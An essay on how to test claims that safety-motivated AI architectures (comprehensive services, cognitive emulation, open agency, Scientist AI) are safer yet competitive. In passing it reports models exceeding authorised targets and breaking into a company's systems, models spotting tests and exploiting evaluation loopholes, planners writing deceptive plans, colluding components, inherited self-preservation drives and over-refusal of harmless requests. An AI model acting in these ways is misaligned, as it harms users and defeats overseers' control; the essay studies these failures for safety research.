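# What a convincing demonstration of a safer AI architecture would require

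## Safer designs and the conventional systems they are compared with

A safety-motivated architecture is an AI model or system design that developers choose mainly because they expect its structure to make it safer. The best-known proposals would split the work among many bounded services, build systems that reason in steps a person could follow, or let an AI system plan only where a formal model of the world can check the plan. All of them depart from the conventional baseline, which is a very large model that developers train end to end and then correct with further training and outside controls. Claims that a new design is "safer" or "as capable" are comparisons with this baseline, so anyone judging them needs a clear picture of it.

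The conventional systems that a safer design must be compared with change quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in one ten-day period, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders cannot download any of these, and the companies disclose little about how they made them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, is more than 190 pages long but describes the training process in less than one page. The fullest accounts of how models are trained come from developers who publish their models openly.

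### How a conventional system is built

Most leading models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Transformers also have a mechanism called attention, which determines which parts of the input matter most to the part being processed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a system into stages, from data collection to updates after release. Two training stages and one assembly stage matter here.

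The first training stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts wrongly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, for example, documented its whole build in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Its largest model has about 375 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token (a word or a piece of one). The team trained it to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It then used a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, including longer documents and records of AI agents at work.

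Post-training then makes the broad but unfocused base model useful, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2 team let its model act in an isolated computer, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, while a program called a verifier scored the outcome. The team trained five specialist versions this way, averaged their weights to produce one model, and closed the remaining gaps with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar method, in which specialists also go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a single new model then learns to reproduce their outputs.

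The last step turns the model into a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The software around a model that lets it plan, pursue goals and act on a computer is called "scaffolding", and it contributes a good deal to the system's performance. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model and an updated harness (another word for scaffolding) together finished tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the previous model and harness.

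According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs, which lets it write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. A fair comparison would therefore use a conventional system with reinforcement learning, tools and enough computing power to reason at length, rather than a bare pretrained transformer.

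### What counts as an architectural change

Some changes alter the model itself. K2-Horizon, a model with 36 billion weights, uses Mixture-of-Value Attention, in which one calculation inside the attention mechanism has 64 alternative sub-units and the network uses four of them for each token. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing three of every four attention layers with a kind that needs fewer resources, which cuts the memory and computation for a million tokens of input to about a quarter. The K2 team, which kept the transformer as its base, wanted stronger reasoning, and the developers of Solar Open 2 wanted to handle longer inputs with fewer resources. Neither team was aiming for safety. A change made for safety might, for example, force the model's intermediate reasoning into a form that people can inspect.

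Other designs keep the same models but change how developers assemble them. Developers can use many narrow models with limited permissions instead of one broad model, or have a separate checker review a planner's proposals. Conventional systems already include some safeguards of this kind. OpenAI's Auto-review, for example, can block a coding agent's proposed actions. On an internal benchmark of unsafe computer use, where lower scores are better, OpenAI reports that adding Auto-review reduced the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 22.0% to 4.3% and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. It therefore removed about four fifths of the first model's failures and a quarter of the second's. These are OpenAI's own figures on its own test, but they suggest that the benefit of a structural safeguard depends heavily on the model it is used with. Safeguards like Auto-review also blur the line between conventional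 systems and the alternatives compared with them. A reasonable way to distinguish the two is by whether the argument for safety rests mainly on the structure or treats it as a backstop.

Safety training that leaves a model's design unchanged does not count as architecture here. Anthropic post-trained Claude Opus 5 toward a written set of values that it calls a constitution, and during training it also had a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. The two versions behave differently but have the same design. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) intervenes earlier, by adding synthetic data to the pretraining mix, and stresses that this needs no new algorithm or architecture.

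A new architecture still has to outperform safety training. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Comparing a safer design only with an untrained or outdated baseline therefore shows very little. However, training gains may not carry over from one release to the next. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged the later GPT-6.2 Astra to be "pretty misaligned" and prone to chase whatever an automated grader rewards. This is one reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but such worries lead people to look for safety in a model's architecture.

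### The safety property and the alignment tax

The claimed safety property is the specific behaviour or limit that the architecture's designers say it guarantees or makes more likely, such as "The agent never contacts a machine outside an approved list." "The agent is safe" is too broad, because safety has many components and a system can improve on one while getting worse on another. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did better than its predecessors on an automated audit of behaviour but was slightly more inclined than Claude Opus 4.8 to invent facts. A property also needs a threat model, which states the failures or attackers it should withstand. A limit that holds when the model makes mistakes may fail when a user deliberately tries to break it.

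Making an AI system safer usually involves a trade-off. Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned one, including money, developer time, computing power and lost performance. The tax can range from zero, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned version, to the loss of all performance. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* records researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between finding ways to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination among developers, and reducing it by improving the methods. A safety-motivated architecture presented as competitive is an attempt to reduce the tax. If it falls short, the design may still be worth having, but its backers need somebody willing to accept the remaining tax.

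Machine-learning papers often use a narrower measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the weights before safety training, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for the weights afterwards, and $\Phi$ for the score on a general set of tests $D_{\text{eval}}$. If a model scores 80 before and 77 after, the tax is three points.

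The usual figure is convenient, but it reports only the net change in performance, so a small average loss can hide a large one for particular users. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the answers of six model families, item by item, before and after post-training in general, not safety training alone. Each family failed some grammar items it had previously solved and solved others it had previously failed. Losses outnumbered gains in every case, by ratios ranging from 1.4 to 1 to 5 to 1. Models lost 8.0% of the items they had solved in the best-resourced languages and 25.4% in languages with few or no resources.

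The formula is also hard to apply to a new architecture, because it assumes one model with a "before" and an "after", and a new design has no "before". Somebody has to build or choose a separate conventional system to serve as the "before" in the subtraction, and the size of the tax will depend on how strong that system is. The formula also leaves out the effort of building the new design. *Alignment Pretraining* includes this by counting implementation complexity as well as lost capability.

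### Training and performance competitiveness

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry it out without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI, such as filling the economic roles they intend for it.

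In imitative amplification, one of Hubinger's cases, a model learns to imitate a human who answers questions with the model's help, and the cycle repeats. Whether the method is training-competitive depends on how efficiently a model can learn from imitation and, in the version with regular safety inspections, on whether the models are ever transparent enough to pass. Whether it is performance-competitive depends on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. If some problems can be solved only by sudden insight, the method could be training-competitive and still produce a system that cannot solve them.

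Whether a safer design passes Hubinger's training test depends on the developer's lead over its competitors as well as on the design itself. A developer a year ahead can absorb a delay that would erase a one-month lead. Three companies released flagship models within the same ten days, so it seems unwise to assume a long lead.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the same two categories but renames the first "implementation competitiveness", meaning how hard the proposal is to execute. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date. Date should be considered separately because a design can match today's systems in performance and price but arrive after better ones have replaced them. Running costs also matter, since a design that is cheap to train may need several models to check one another on every request.

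### The joint claim

A developer has to demonstrate that the design is safer than the baseline on the stated property, that it is competitive with the baseline, and that both remain true as systems grow.

Each part of this standard is easy to meet alone. A system that refuses every request will never write malware or act outside its authorised scope, at any size, but it is useless. Hubinger makes the same point about the proposal to "do nothing", which is quite safe but leaves the world as it would have been anyway. A copy of the baseline is just as easy to produce, and it is competitive but no safer. A toy design may be both safer than a toy baseline and equally good at toy problems, but this doesn't establish whether the result would hold for larger systems.

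Milder forms of the refusing system exist in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra checks can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". Anthropic reports both how often Claude Opus 5 declines harmless requests and how well it handles harmful ones, and TecAdmin relays the company's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 blocks legitimate requests about 55% less often than the previous version. A tester who doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests cannot tell a better design from one that just refuses more.

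Even a detailed design document cannot settle the joint claim. Hubinger's paper carefully analyzes eleven proposals, but most of its verdicts on competitiveness are conditional. For example, a method will be competitive if language imitation proves efficient enough, or if reinforcement learning turns out to be necessary anyway. Researchers can only find out whether such conditions hold by building the systems and measuring them.

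Small prototypes are more informative because they produce results, but those results may not hold at full scale. The K2 team chose its mix of training data using the scores it predicted for full-scale models rather than scores from small trial runs. Some quantities do extrapolate well. Four of the team's models, nearly a factor of ten apart in size, followed almost the same curve of prediction error once the team normalised it. Behaviour was less consistent across sizes. The reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics made the smallest model's outputs much less varied, so the team had to alternate mathematics with coding. The small models also tended to repeat themselves in loops on long tasks. A prototype can therefore fail for reasons that would not affect a larger model.

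A prototype can also appear safe only because it is weak, which is the more dangerous error. A small planner may respect its checker because it is not capable enough to get around it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A prototype too weak to do either gives no evidence about how a successor that can do so would behave.

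## What critics asked of services, cognitive emulation and open agency

The best-known proposals for safer designs have drawn years of criticism, mostly about whether a safe version could compete. The proposals were published as arguments and plans before there were systems to measure, so the critics responded with arguments too. Many of the objections are predictions about what will happen when somebody builds the design, so an experiment could confirm or refute them.

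### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI could become generally capable without anyone building a single generally capable agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), many separate services each perform a bounded task and together cover whatever people need. His main example is a translation system, which takes in a text, returns another text and stops. It may need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry to translate well, but training for quality and efficiency would focus its computation on the text it was translating, so broad knowledge would not by itself lead to strategic behaviour.

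The collection becomes comprehensive because services can also build new services. Some would interpret a client's request or suggest designs, and others would test, monitor and upgrade the result. As AI automates more of this work, AI technology improves faster without any system having to rewrite itself.

Drexler expected safety to come partly from short time horizons. Concerns about AI systems that gather resources or resist shutdown mostly involve goals that reach into the indefinite future, and a service whose task ends has no such goal. He also expected safety to come from limits on each component. Developers decide what information, computing power and communication channels it gets, so they can understand the whole system fairly well even when every network inside it is opaque. Services can also compete with and check one another, and models that predict human disapproval can screen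 their proposals. But Drexler's report also has a section on the "ample risks" of the services model, and it lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the combined system as a subject for further study.

Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler. He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that competes with a unified agent.

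Ngo's dilemma does not rule out a middle range in which services are small enough to check and large enough to be useful. Nobody can find that range by argument, but a developer could look for it by building the same system with, say, three, ten and fifty services and measuring the safety and capability of each version. If no version does acceptably on both, Ngo is right about that design.

Ngo expected trouble when services are small, because many complex tasks do not divide cleanly. His example was writing his own essay. He relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, reading and background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote, and he could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He did not deny that a powerful AI system might have modules, but he objected to requiring modules and interfaces that people specify or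 can understand, because networks that learn their own internal structure were already outperforming hand-designed ones. Loosening the requirement doesn't help. If any useful computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and the word no longer implies anything about safety.

Even tasks that can be split among separate services may end up being combined again. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and if many services need similar faculties, it takes less work to build them once.

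Whether modular systems or single models perform better probably depends on scale. Human-designed structure helps most when data and computing power are scarce, and end-to-end training tends to overtake it once they are plentiful. This happens later for harder tasks, so assembled systems may do the most difficult work while single models take over tasks that those systems did a few years earlier. A modular design that wins a comparison today may therefore lose at a larger scale, and a test at one scale would not reveal this.

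Drexler maintained that broad abilities are best built by composing well-focused ones. He considered end-to-end training powerful, but argued that a broad set of abilities involves many tasks with different inputs and outputs, so there is no single "end to end" to train. Knowledge of organic synthesis helps little with ancient Greek, so separating them should barely reduce performance. Developers could jointly fine-tune services that often work together, or let them exchange numerical codes instead of words.

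Joint tuning would recover some of the lost performance, but it would weaken the safety argument. As services adapt to one another, it becomes harder to know what information each one holds or to notice when one misbehaves. A demonstration therefore has to test capability and safety on the same version. A team that reports capability from a tightly integrated version and safety from a loosely coupled one has not shown that either version is both capable and safe.

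A system of services also needs a component to choose and combine them. Ngo called this component the overseer and thought it could be the most dangerous part. To handle arbitrary new tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to plan, and it would have to run for long periods to carry out complicated plans. An overseer trained to pursue goals could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services as well, and Drexler's report does describe coordination as another service. This again raises the question of whether a system divided this way can compete.

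A system built from bounded parts may still be unsafe. Suppose a planner thinks for an hour, writes a plan and stops, and an executor carries out the plan one step at a time. Neither has a long-term goal, but if asked for a cure for cancer, the planner could still write a plan that involves deceiving the people who might interfere. The danger is now in the plan rather than in the system's goals, which is an improvement because somebody can read the plan before the executor acts on it. However, a developer in a hurry might drop the readable format and have the planner write directly for the executor. Testers should therefore examine the assembled system on long tasks, including a version in which nobody reads the plan.

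Drexler and Ngo disagreed about whether competition would lead people to hand strategic decisions to AI. Drexler thought speed gives people a reason to hand over tactical decisions, but that competition gives them little incentive to hand over strategic ones, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. Ngo expected efficiency to push companies to hand over strategy too. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it, he argued, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Narrow systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and takes actions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

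The two positions differ on how useful a human reviewer will be. Testers can measure this by running the system with and without one and recording the quality, cost and time of the work. If the reviewer catches serious errors and adds little time or expense, operators have a reason to keep the role. If the reviewer approves everything and doubles the time the work takes, operators will probably remove the role, and a safety result that relied on it will no longer hold in deployment.

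In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued more generally that competition favors agents. People will prefer a system that acts to one that only advises, because it saves them work. A system that acts can also become more capable, since it can choose which data to collect and which computations to run. Defenders of services can answer that a collection of services would get much of the same benefit, because separate development services would improve the others. But the market has mostly gone the way Branwen expected, since the conventional baseline is now a tool-using agent.

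Drexler's report appeared at the start of 2019, shortly before large language models changed the economics of specialisation. Readers can easily take it to describe a world where developers train a separate model for each task. A foundation model, one large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, makes that wasteful. If 1,000 tasks each needed a separate model costing $100 million, the total would be $100 billion. If a foundation model cost $1 billion and each adaptation cost $1 million, the total would be $2 billion. These figures are invented, but the advantage grows with the number of tasks.

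Recent training methods that merge specialists into one model, as with K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4, are close to the consolidation that Ngo expected. Specialised models are still useful because a small adapted model is cheaper to run than a large general one. But specialists now tend to be adapted from the same foundation model and may share its flaws. A planner and a checker built this way could miss the same mistakes, so a tester should measure how often they fail together and compare that with a pair built from different foundation models.

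The capability side of Ngo's dilemma looks stronger now than it did in 2019. Whether small services are safer is still an open question, and Ngo thought CAIS was most valuable as a research agenda for investigating it.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London start-up founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, wants to limit how an AI system thinks as well as what it works on. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." These systems would reproduce the logical steps of human thought, not the neurons behind them. A step may run on a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it behaves as the human step would and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background.

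Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows how. This includes most of modern machine learning and much human intuition. Developers of a cognitive emulation, or CoEm, would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it remains. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers have to label any code that lacks the usual memory protections.

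The expected safety benefit comes from familiarity. People have long experience of what humans can do and how they fail, and laws and institutions are built on the assumption that those limits hold. A system that stays within the human range should fail in recognisable ways, and its developers should know before it leaves that range. Conjecture's proposed test is that it should be possible to replace the people in any organisation with CoEms without drastically changing how the organisation behaves. The company hopes to replace the risk of uncontrolled behaviour with the more ordinary risk of misuse. It does not say that a CoEm would share human values or resist a malicious user.

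Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) came out five months later and was somewhat more concrete. It proposed that developers train language models for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly inside larger workflows that users could read and edit, with a person involved throughout. It also made the stronger promise of "guarantees about what the system will do" and why it will do it. Such a guarantee needs a precise statement and a method of checking it, but the introduction provided neither.

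Conjecture deliberately withheld most technical information because other developers were racing to build powerful AI, which left outsiders asking basic questions. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked whether the approach could compete with systems that rely on Magic, or whether it would work only if governments banned them. Conjecture replied that it would answer the community's questions in a post within a couple of weeks. A reader later asked under the same list whether the answers were still coming.

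Conjecture's own writing suggests a need for a ban, or at least some restriction. In its original proposal, Conjecture accepts that cognitive emulation is a slower path to general AI. A footnote compares this with chess, where AlphaZero learned by playing itself and is far stronger than Deep Blue, which needed a lot of custom human work. The later introduction describes CoEm systems as deliberately less powerful than superintelligence. Leahy has since said that the choice between legible and illegible capabilities is political, not technical. Conjecture thus expects an alignment tax on the most capable systems and wants governments to impose it on everyone.

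A fair test would require the company to support only the narrower claim that a CoEm can do human-level work about as well and as cheaply as a conventional system. If a CoEm can't do this, the case for using it depends entirely on regulation.

A separate difficulty with a human-level bound is that a system could match a person on every individual task and still be very unlike one if it ran a thousand times faster or in ten thousand copies. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* points out that an AI system may write in seconds what takes a person hours, and may answer every email at once. Social institutions depend on human delays in ways nobody fully understands. For example, large protests are hard to organise partly because people need time to coordinate, and a population of fast emulations would not need that time.

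Leahy conceded something similar in a 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute. He expected that someone could make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by changing some variables, at which point the safety argument would fail. The bound therefore depends partly on settings that an operator chooses. Testers should raise the speed, memory, number of copies and size of the underlying models to find where the system leaves the human range, and check whether its developers predicted that point correctly.

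Chess also shows how hard it may be to remove the Magic. A strong player's sense of which moves look promising comes from thousands of games and puzzles, and the player usually cannot explain it. An emulation that leaves this sense out may play badly, but one that includes it relies on an opaque component for its most important work. How much performance drops when simpler parts that people understand replace the opaque ones is therefore a better measure of how well people understand the system than the number of readable steps.

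Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. Leahy's plan involved keeping a working CoEm secure in cooperation with governments. Outsiders would have trouble telling it from any other locked-away model, and the public would have to take its safety properties on trust. The remedy is to let independent evaluators choose the tests, inspect the system's workings and publish what they find, including failures.

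A successful demonstration might also lead other developers to copy the architecture, and they would have no obligation to keep its human review, task restrictions or readable intermediate steps. Testers can estimate how tempting it would be to drop these limits by removing them in a secure setting. If the system becomes much more capable, imitators will have a strong reason to leave them out. If it becomes less capable, safety and capability depend on each other in that design.

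Conjecture has since published *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), which divides the work into five phases, with cognitive emulation as the last. The earlier phases have produced Tactics, an online platform for writing and running small AI programs, and CTAC, a programming language that Leahy and Alfour describe as an early proof of concept. The roadmap also describes an "empty" language model that would learn patterns of reasoning first and facts later, so that developers know what went into it. Leahy and Alfour say this is too expensive for them to build, and that they are instead studying how to fine-tune existing models predictably. They report having done a fair amount of work on cognitive emulation itself but defer explaining it.

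The most informative evidence in the roadmap comes from Voyager, a system built by others in which the language model GPT-4 plays the game Minecraft by writing short programs, storing them as skills and reusing them in later programs. People can read each skill, so the system gains abilities in a form they can check. Leahy and Alfour admire the design but noticed that the library was turning into a collection of overlapping special cases as it grew. Early skills had sensible names such as "craftChest.js", while later ones included "catchFiveFishSafely.js" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js". A system may therefore become harder to understand as it grows, even if each file is still readable, so a demonstration should track how long reviewers take to find a planted fault as the system gets larger.

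In April 2025, the newest articles on Conjecture's website were from December 2024 and included tutorials for building simple games with Tactics. As far as its public writing shows, the company has not compared a cognitive emulation with a conventional system on safety or capability.

### Open agency

Two further proposals are called "open agency", and both separate planning from action. To make the plan trustworthy, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) relies on a division of roles, while David Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) relies on proof.

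Drexler's approach extends the services idea to large undertakings and is modelled on human organisations. Several AI systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and people choose one. Further systems then carry it out in limited steps, with limited budgets, while monitors watch the results. This answers part of Ngo's worry about the overseer, because no single component both forms the plan and can carry it out.

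Dividing the roles does not make a system interpretable, however. A written plan shows what the system proposes but not why, and the people choosing a plan may not understand its consequences. The arrangement also needs proposers and critics that do not cooperate against the people they serve. Drexler argued in 2019 that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. His claim seems more plausible for systems with different designs and training histories than for copies of one foundation model, which might behave alike without exchanging messages. Testers could train some components to collude and see whether the rest of the arrangement exposes them.

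Dalrymple's architecture requires much stronger assurance. People and AI systems first build a formal world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. People then agree on a formal specification of the outcomes to avoid. An AI system looks for a plan and supplies evidence that it meets the specification, and a separate program checks the evidence. The plan goes ahead only if the check succeeds, and then only for a limited period.

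In simplified form, the checker has to establish that

$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} P_M(\text{plan } \pi \text{ violates the specification before time } T) \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of world models that the builders consider possible, $P_M$ is the probability according to one of those models, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance of failure. Using a set of models allows for ignorance, since the plan has to be acceptable under the worst of them. The planner itself can remain a black box, because the argument for safety rests on the model, the specification and the checker.

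One doubt is whether anyone can build a good enough world model. A proof about a model doesn't cover what the model leaves out. If a plan is proved to fail with probability at most $\varepsilon$ under the closest model, and that model's probabilities differ from the real ones by up to $\delta$, the real chance of failure can be as high as $\varepsilon + \delta$. For example, if a plan is proved to fail at most 0.1% of the time, but the model may be wrong by five percentage points, the plan could really fail up to 5.1% of the time. A better proof cannot reduce the five points that come from model error. A powerful planner also searches for plans that score well under the model, and some will score well only because the model is wrong. Accuracy on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that the model is good enough. Testers need to compare the model's predictions with reality on the plans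 the planner selects, and on unusual events they held out when building the model.

Part of Dalrymple's response to this difficulty is that the specification need not capture everything people value if it can rule out the worst outcomes. The model would then have to cover only the features that matter for those outcomes. This makes the problem smaller, but somebody still has to decide which features matter, and a harmful side effect may involve one that seemed irrelevant.

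Checking may also be too slow. A model with 100 yes-or-no features has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible states, far too many to examine one by one. Having the planner supply a proof helps, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Checkers can also group similar states and treat a whole group as dangerous if any member might be. This keeps the guarantee sound, but the checker will reject some harmless plans. It rejects more as the groups get coarser, so the system may end up refusing too much.

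It remains unclear which useful tasks fit the scheme. Engineered systems such as electricity grids have known components and measurable limits, so formal models of them already exist in some form. Running a company or negotiating a contract depends on how people will react, and no comparable model of that exists. An architecture limited to engineered systems could be valuable but would not replace a general conventional agent. The most direct test is to fix a list of tasks before building anything, count how many end in an approved and useful plan and at what cost, and compare the results with a conventional agent's on the same list. Dalrymple has continued work on the scheme through Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

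### The objections as tests

The table gives the main objections in a form a tester could act on. Every test needs a conventional baseline and thresholds that the team sets in advance.

| Design | Objection | Observable test | Result that counts against the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Services are either too powerful to be safe or too weak to compete | Build versions with few, several and many services; measure safety and capability for each | No version reaches both thresholds |
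| Services | End-to-end training wins once resources are plentiful | Compare both designs at several levels of data and computing power | The modular design falls further behind at each level |
| Services | Closer integration restores performance but removes the safety benefit | Run the safety tests on the version with the best capability score | Safety falls as integration rises |
| Services | The overseer behaves like an unbounded agent | Give the assembled system long, unfamiliar tasks and inspect its plans and its use of other services | It exceeds its task or permissions although each service passes alone |
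| Services, open agency | Competition pushes people out of the process | Run the system with and without human reviewers; record errors, cost and time | Reviewers add much delay but catch little, or safety depends on reviewers whom operators would remove |
| Services, open agency | Components from one foundation model fail together or collude | Compare checkers from the same and different base models; train some components to collude | Checkers miss the same faults, or collusion goes unnoticed |
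| Cognitive emulation | Human-level limits disappear with speed, copies or larger models | Raise each setting in steps after the developers predict where the limit will fail | The system leaves the human range earlier than predicted |
| Cognitive emulation | Opaque parts do the important work | Replace them with simpler parts that people understand | Most of the capability disappears |
| Cognitive emulation | The system becomes unreadable as it grows | Plant faults in small and large versions and time independent reviewers | Reviewers take much longer or miss more faults in the large version |
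| Cognitive emulation | Outsiders must take safety on trust | Let independent evaluators choose tests, inspect the system and publish results | Evaluators cannot reproduce the developer's safety claims |
| Cognitive emulation | Imitators copy the capability and omit the safety | Remove the limits in a secure setting and measure capability again | Capability rises sharply |
| Open Agency Architecture | The world model omits something important | Compare predictions with outcomes for plans the planner selects and for events withheld from the model-builders | Real failures exceed the proved bound |
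| Open Agency Architecture | Checking is intractable | Increase the size of the model; record checking time and rejections of plans known to be harmless | Checks do not finish, or the checker rejects most harmless plans |
| Open Agency Architecture | Few useful tasks remain | Fix a task list in advance; count approved plans that complete the work | The conventional agent completes far more of the list at similar cost |

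## Writing a claim that a test could refute

Hardly any test could refute the claim that "modular systems are safer", though it is a natural one to make for a design built from bounded services. If a modular system leaks a password, its developers can reply that they used too few modules, or that a conventional system would have leaked it sooner. Either reply may be true, but a team that waits until after a test to define "modular" and "safer" can explain away any result.

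Choosing the terms of a test after seeing the results also produces false successes by chance. Suppose a new design is no safer than its baseline, and a team compares the two on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an advantage that isn't there. The chance that at least one measure shows an advantage is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, so a team that reports only its best measure will look successful most of the time.

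### The parts of a testable claim

Before testing, a team has to decide on the exact design, the safety property, the threat model, the baseline, the non-inferiority margin, the range of scales and the results that would count as failure. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of capability at which the design would still count as competitive. The table shows these parts for an imaginary coding assistant made of 40 services, using illustrative numbers throughout.

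| Part | Wording for the modular assistant |
|---|---|
| Exact design | Version 1.0, with 40 services adapted from one named base model; the team freezes all prompts, permissions and message formats before testing |
| Safety property | The assembled system reaches a file, account or machine outside its written permissions on at most 0.5% of tasks, and at most a quarter as often as the baseline |
| Threat model | The system's own errors, and instructions that an outsider hides in web pages or files; the outsider knows the design but cannot change its weights or permissions |
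| Baseline | A single agent built on the same base model, with reinforcement learning, the same tools, an automatic reviewer of its actions and an equal computing budget |
| Non-inferiority margin | The assistant finishes at most 3 percentage points fewer tasks than the baseline, at no more than 1.5 times the cost per task |
| Range of scales | Base models with 8, 30 and 120 billion weights |
| Failure | The assistant misses any of these limits, at any of the three sizes, on 4,000 new tasks |

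Suppose that at 30 billion weights the baseline goes outside its permissions on 80 of the 4,000 tasks and the assistant on 16. The assistant finishes 71% of the tasks and the baseline 73%, at similar cost. The claim passes the test at that size. At 120 billion weights, the baseline goes outside its permissions on 24 tasks and the assistant on 12. The assistant's rate is only 0.3%, but the claim fails because this is half the baseline's rate rather than a quarter. The company could narrow its claim to models of up to 30 billion weights, but it would have to test the new claim on new tasks, because it chose the limit after seeing these results.

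The wording of the safety property determines what testers count. An assistant with strict permissions might try to open forbidden files hundreds of times and never succeed. Counting successes measures how well the structure contains the models inside it, while counting attempts measures how those models behave. The table counts successes because designers of modular systems usually claim containment as the advantage.

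A comparison also needs a baseline that sometimes fails. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's test, so a safer design could at best have tied with it there. A team should therefore say in advance which results would be inconclusive, such as a baseline that breaks its limits on fewer than 20 tasks. After such a result, the team would need a harder test.

The margin should depend on how large a loss the system's users would accept. If customers would switch to a rival over a two-point difference, a three-point margin is too generous, even if the design lost exactly three points in a pilot. Testers also need a statistical method to tell a real loss from chance.

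### Scientist AI as an example

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing a safety-motivated architecture called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal argument for the safety of the architecture's central component, the Predictor. The argument includes a theorem and is far more precise than "modular systems are safer", but a team would still have to add a lot to it before anyone could test the safety claim.

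The authors want to prevent "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They trace it to both stages of conventional training. A model that learns to imitate human text may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human ratings then rewards outputs for their effect on the raters.

The Predictor receives a statement and any relevant context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. As the podcast host Rob Wiblin puts it, Scientist AI is meant to replace the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

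The ideal answer is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a starting belief on evidence:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context, $P_0$ is the prior (the probabilities before any evidence) and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ records. Nobody can calculate $P_n$ exactly for realistic questions, so developers would train a neural network, $Q$, to approximate it. For harder questions, a second model called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor judges how likely each one is, and the system averages over several sets of these statements. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest, even if it is wrong, when it depends only on the prior, the kind of model and the data, and not on the answer's effects.

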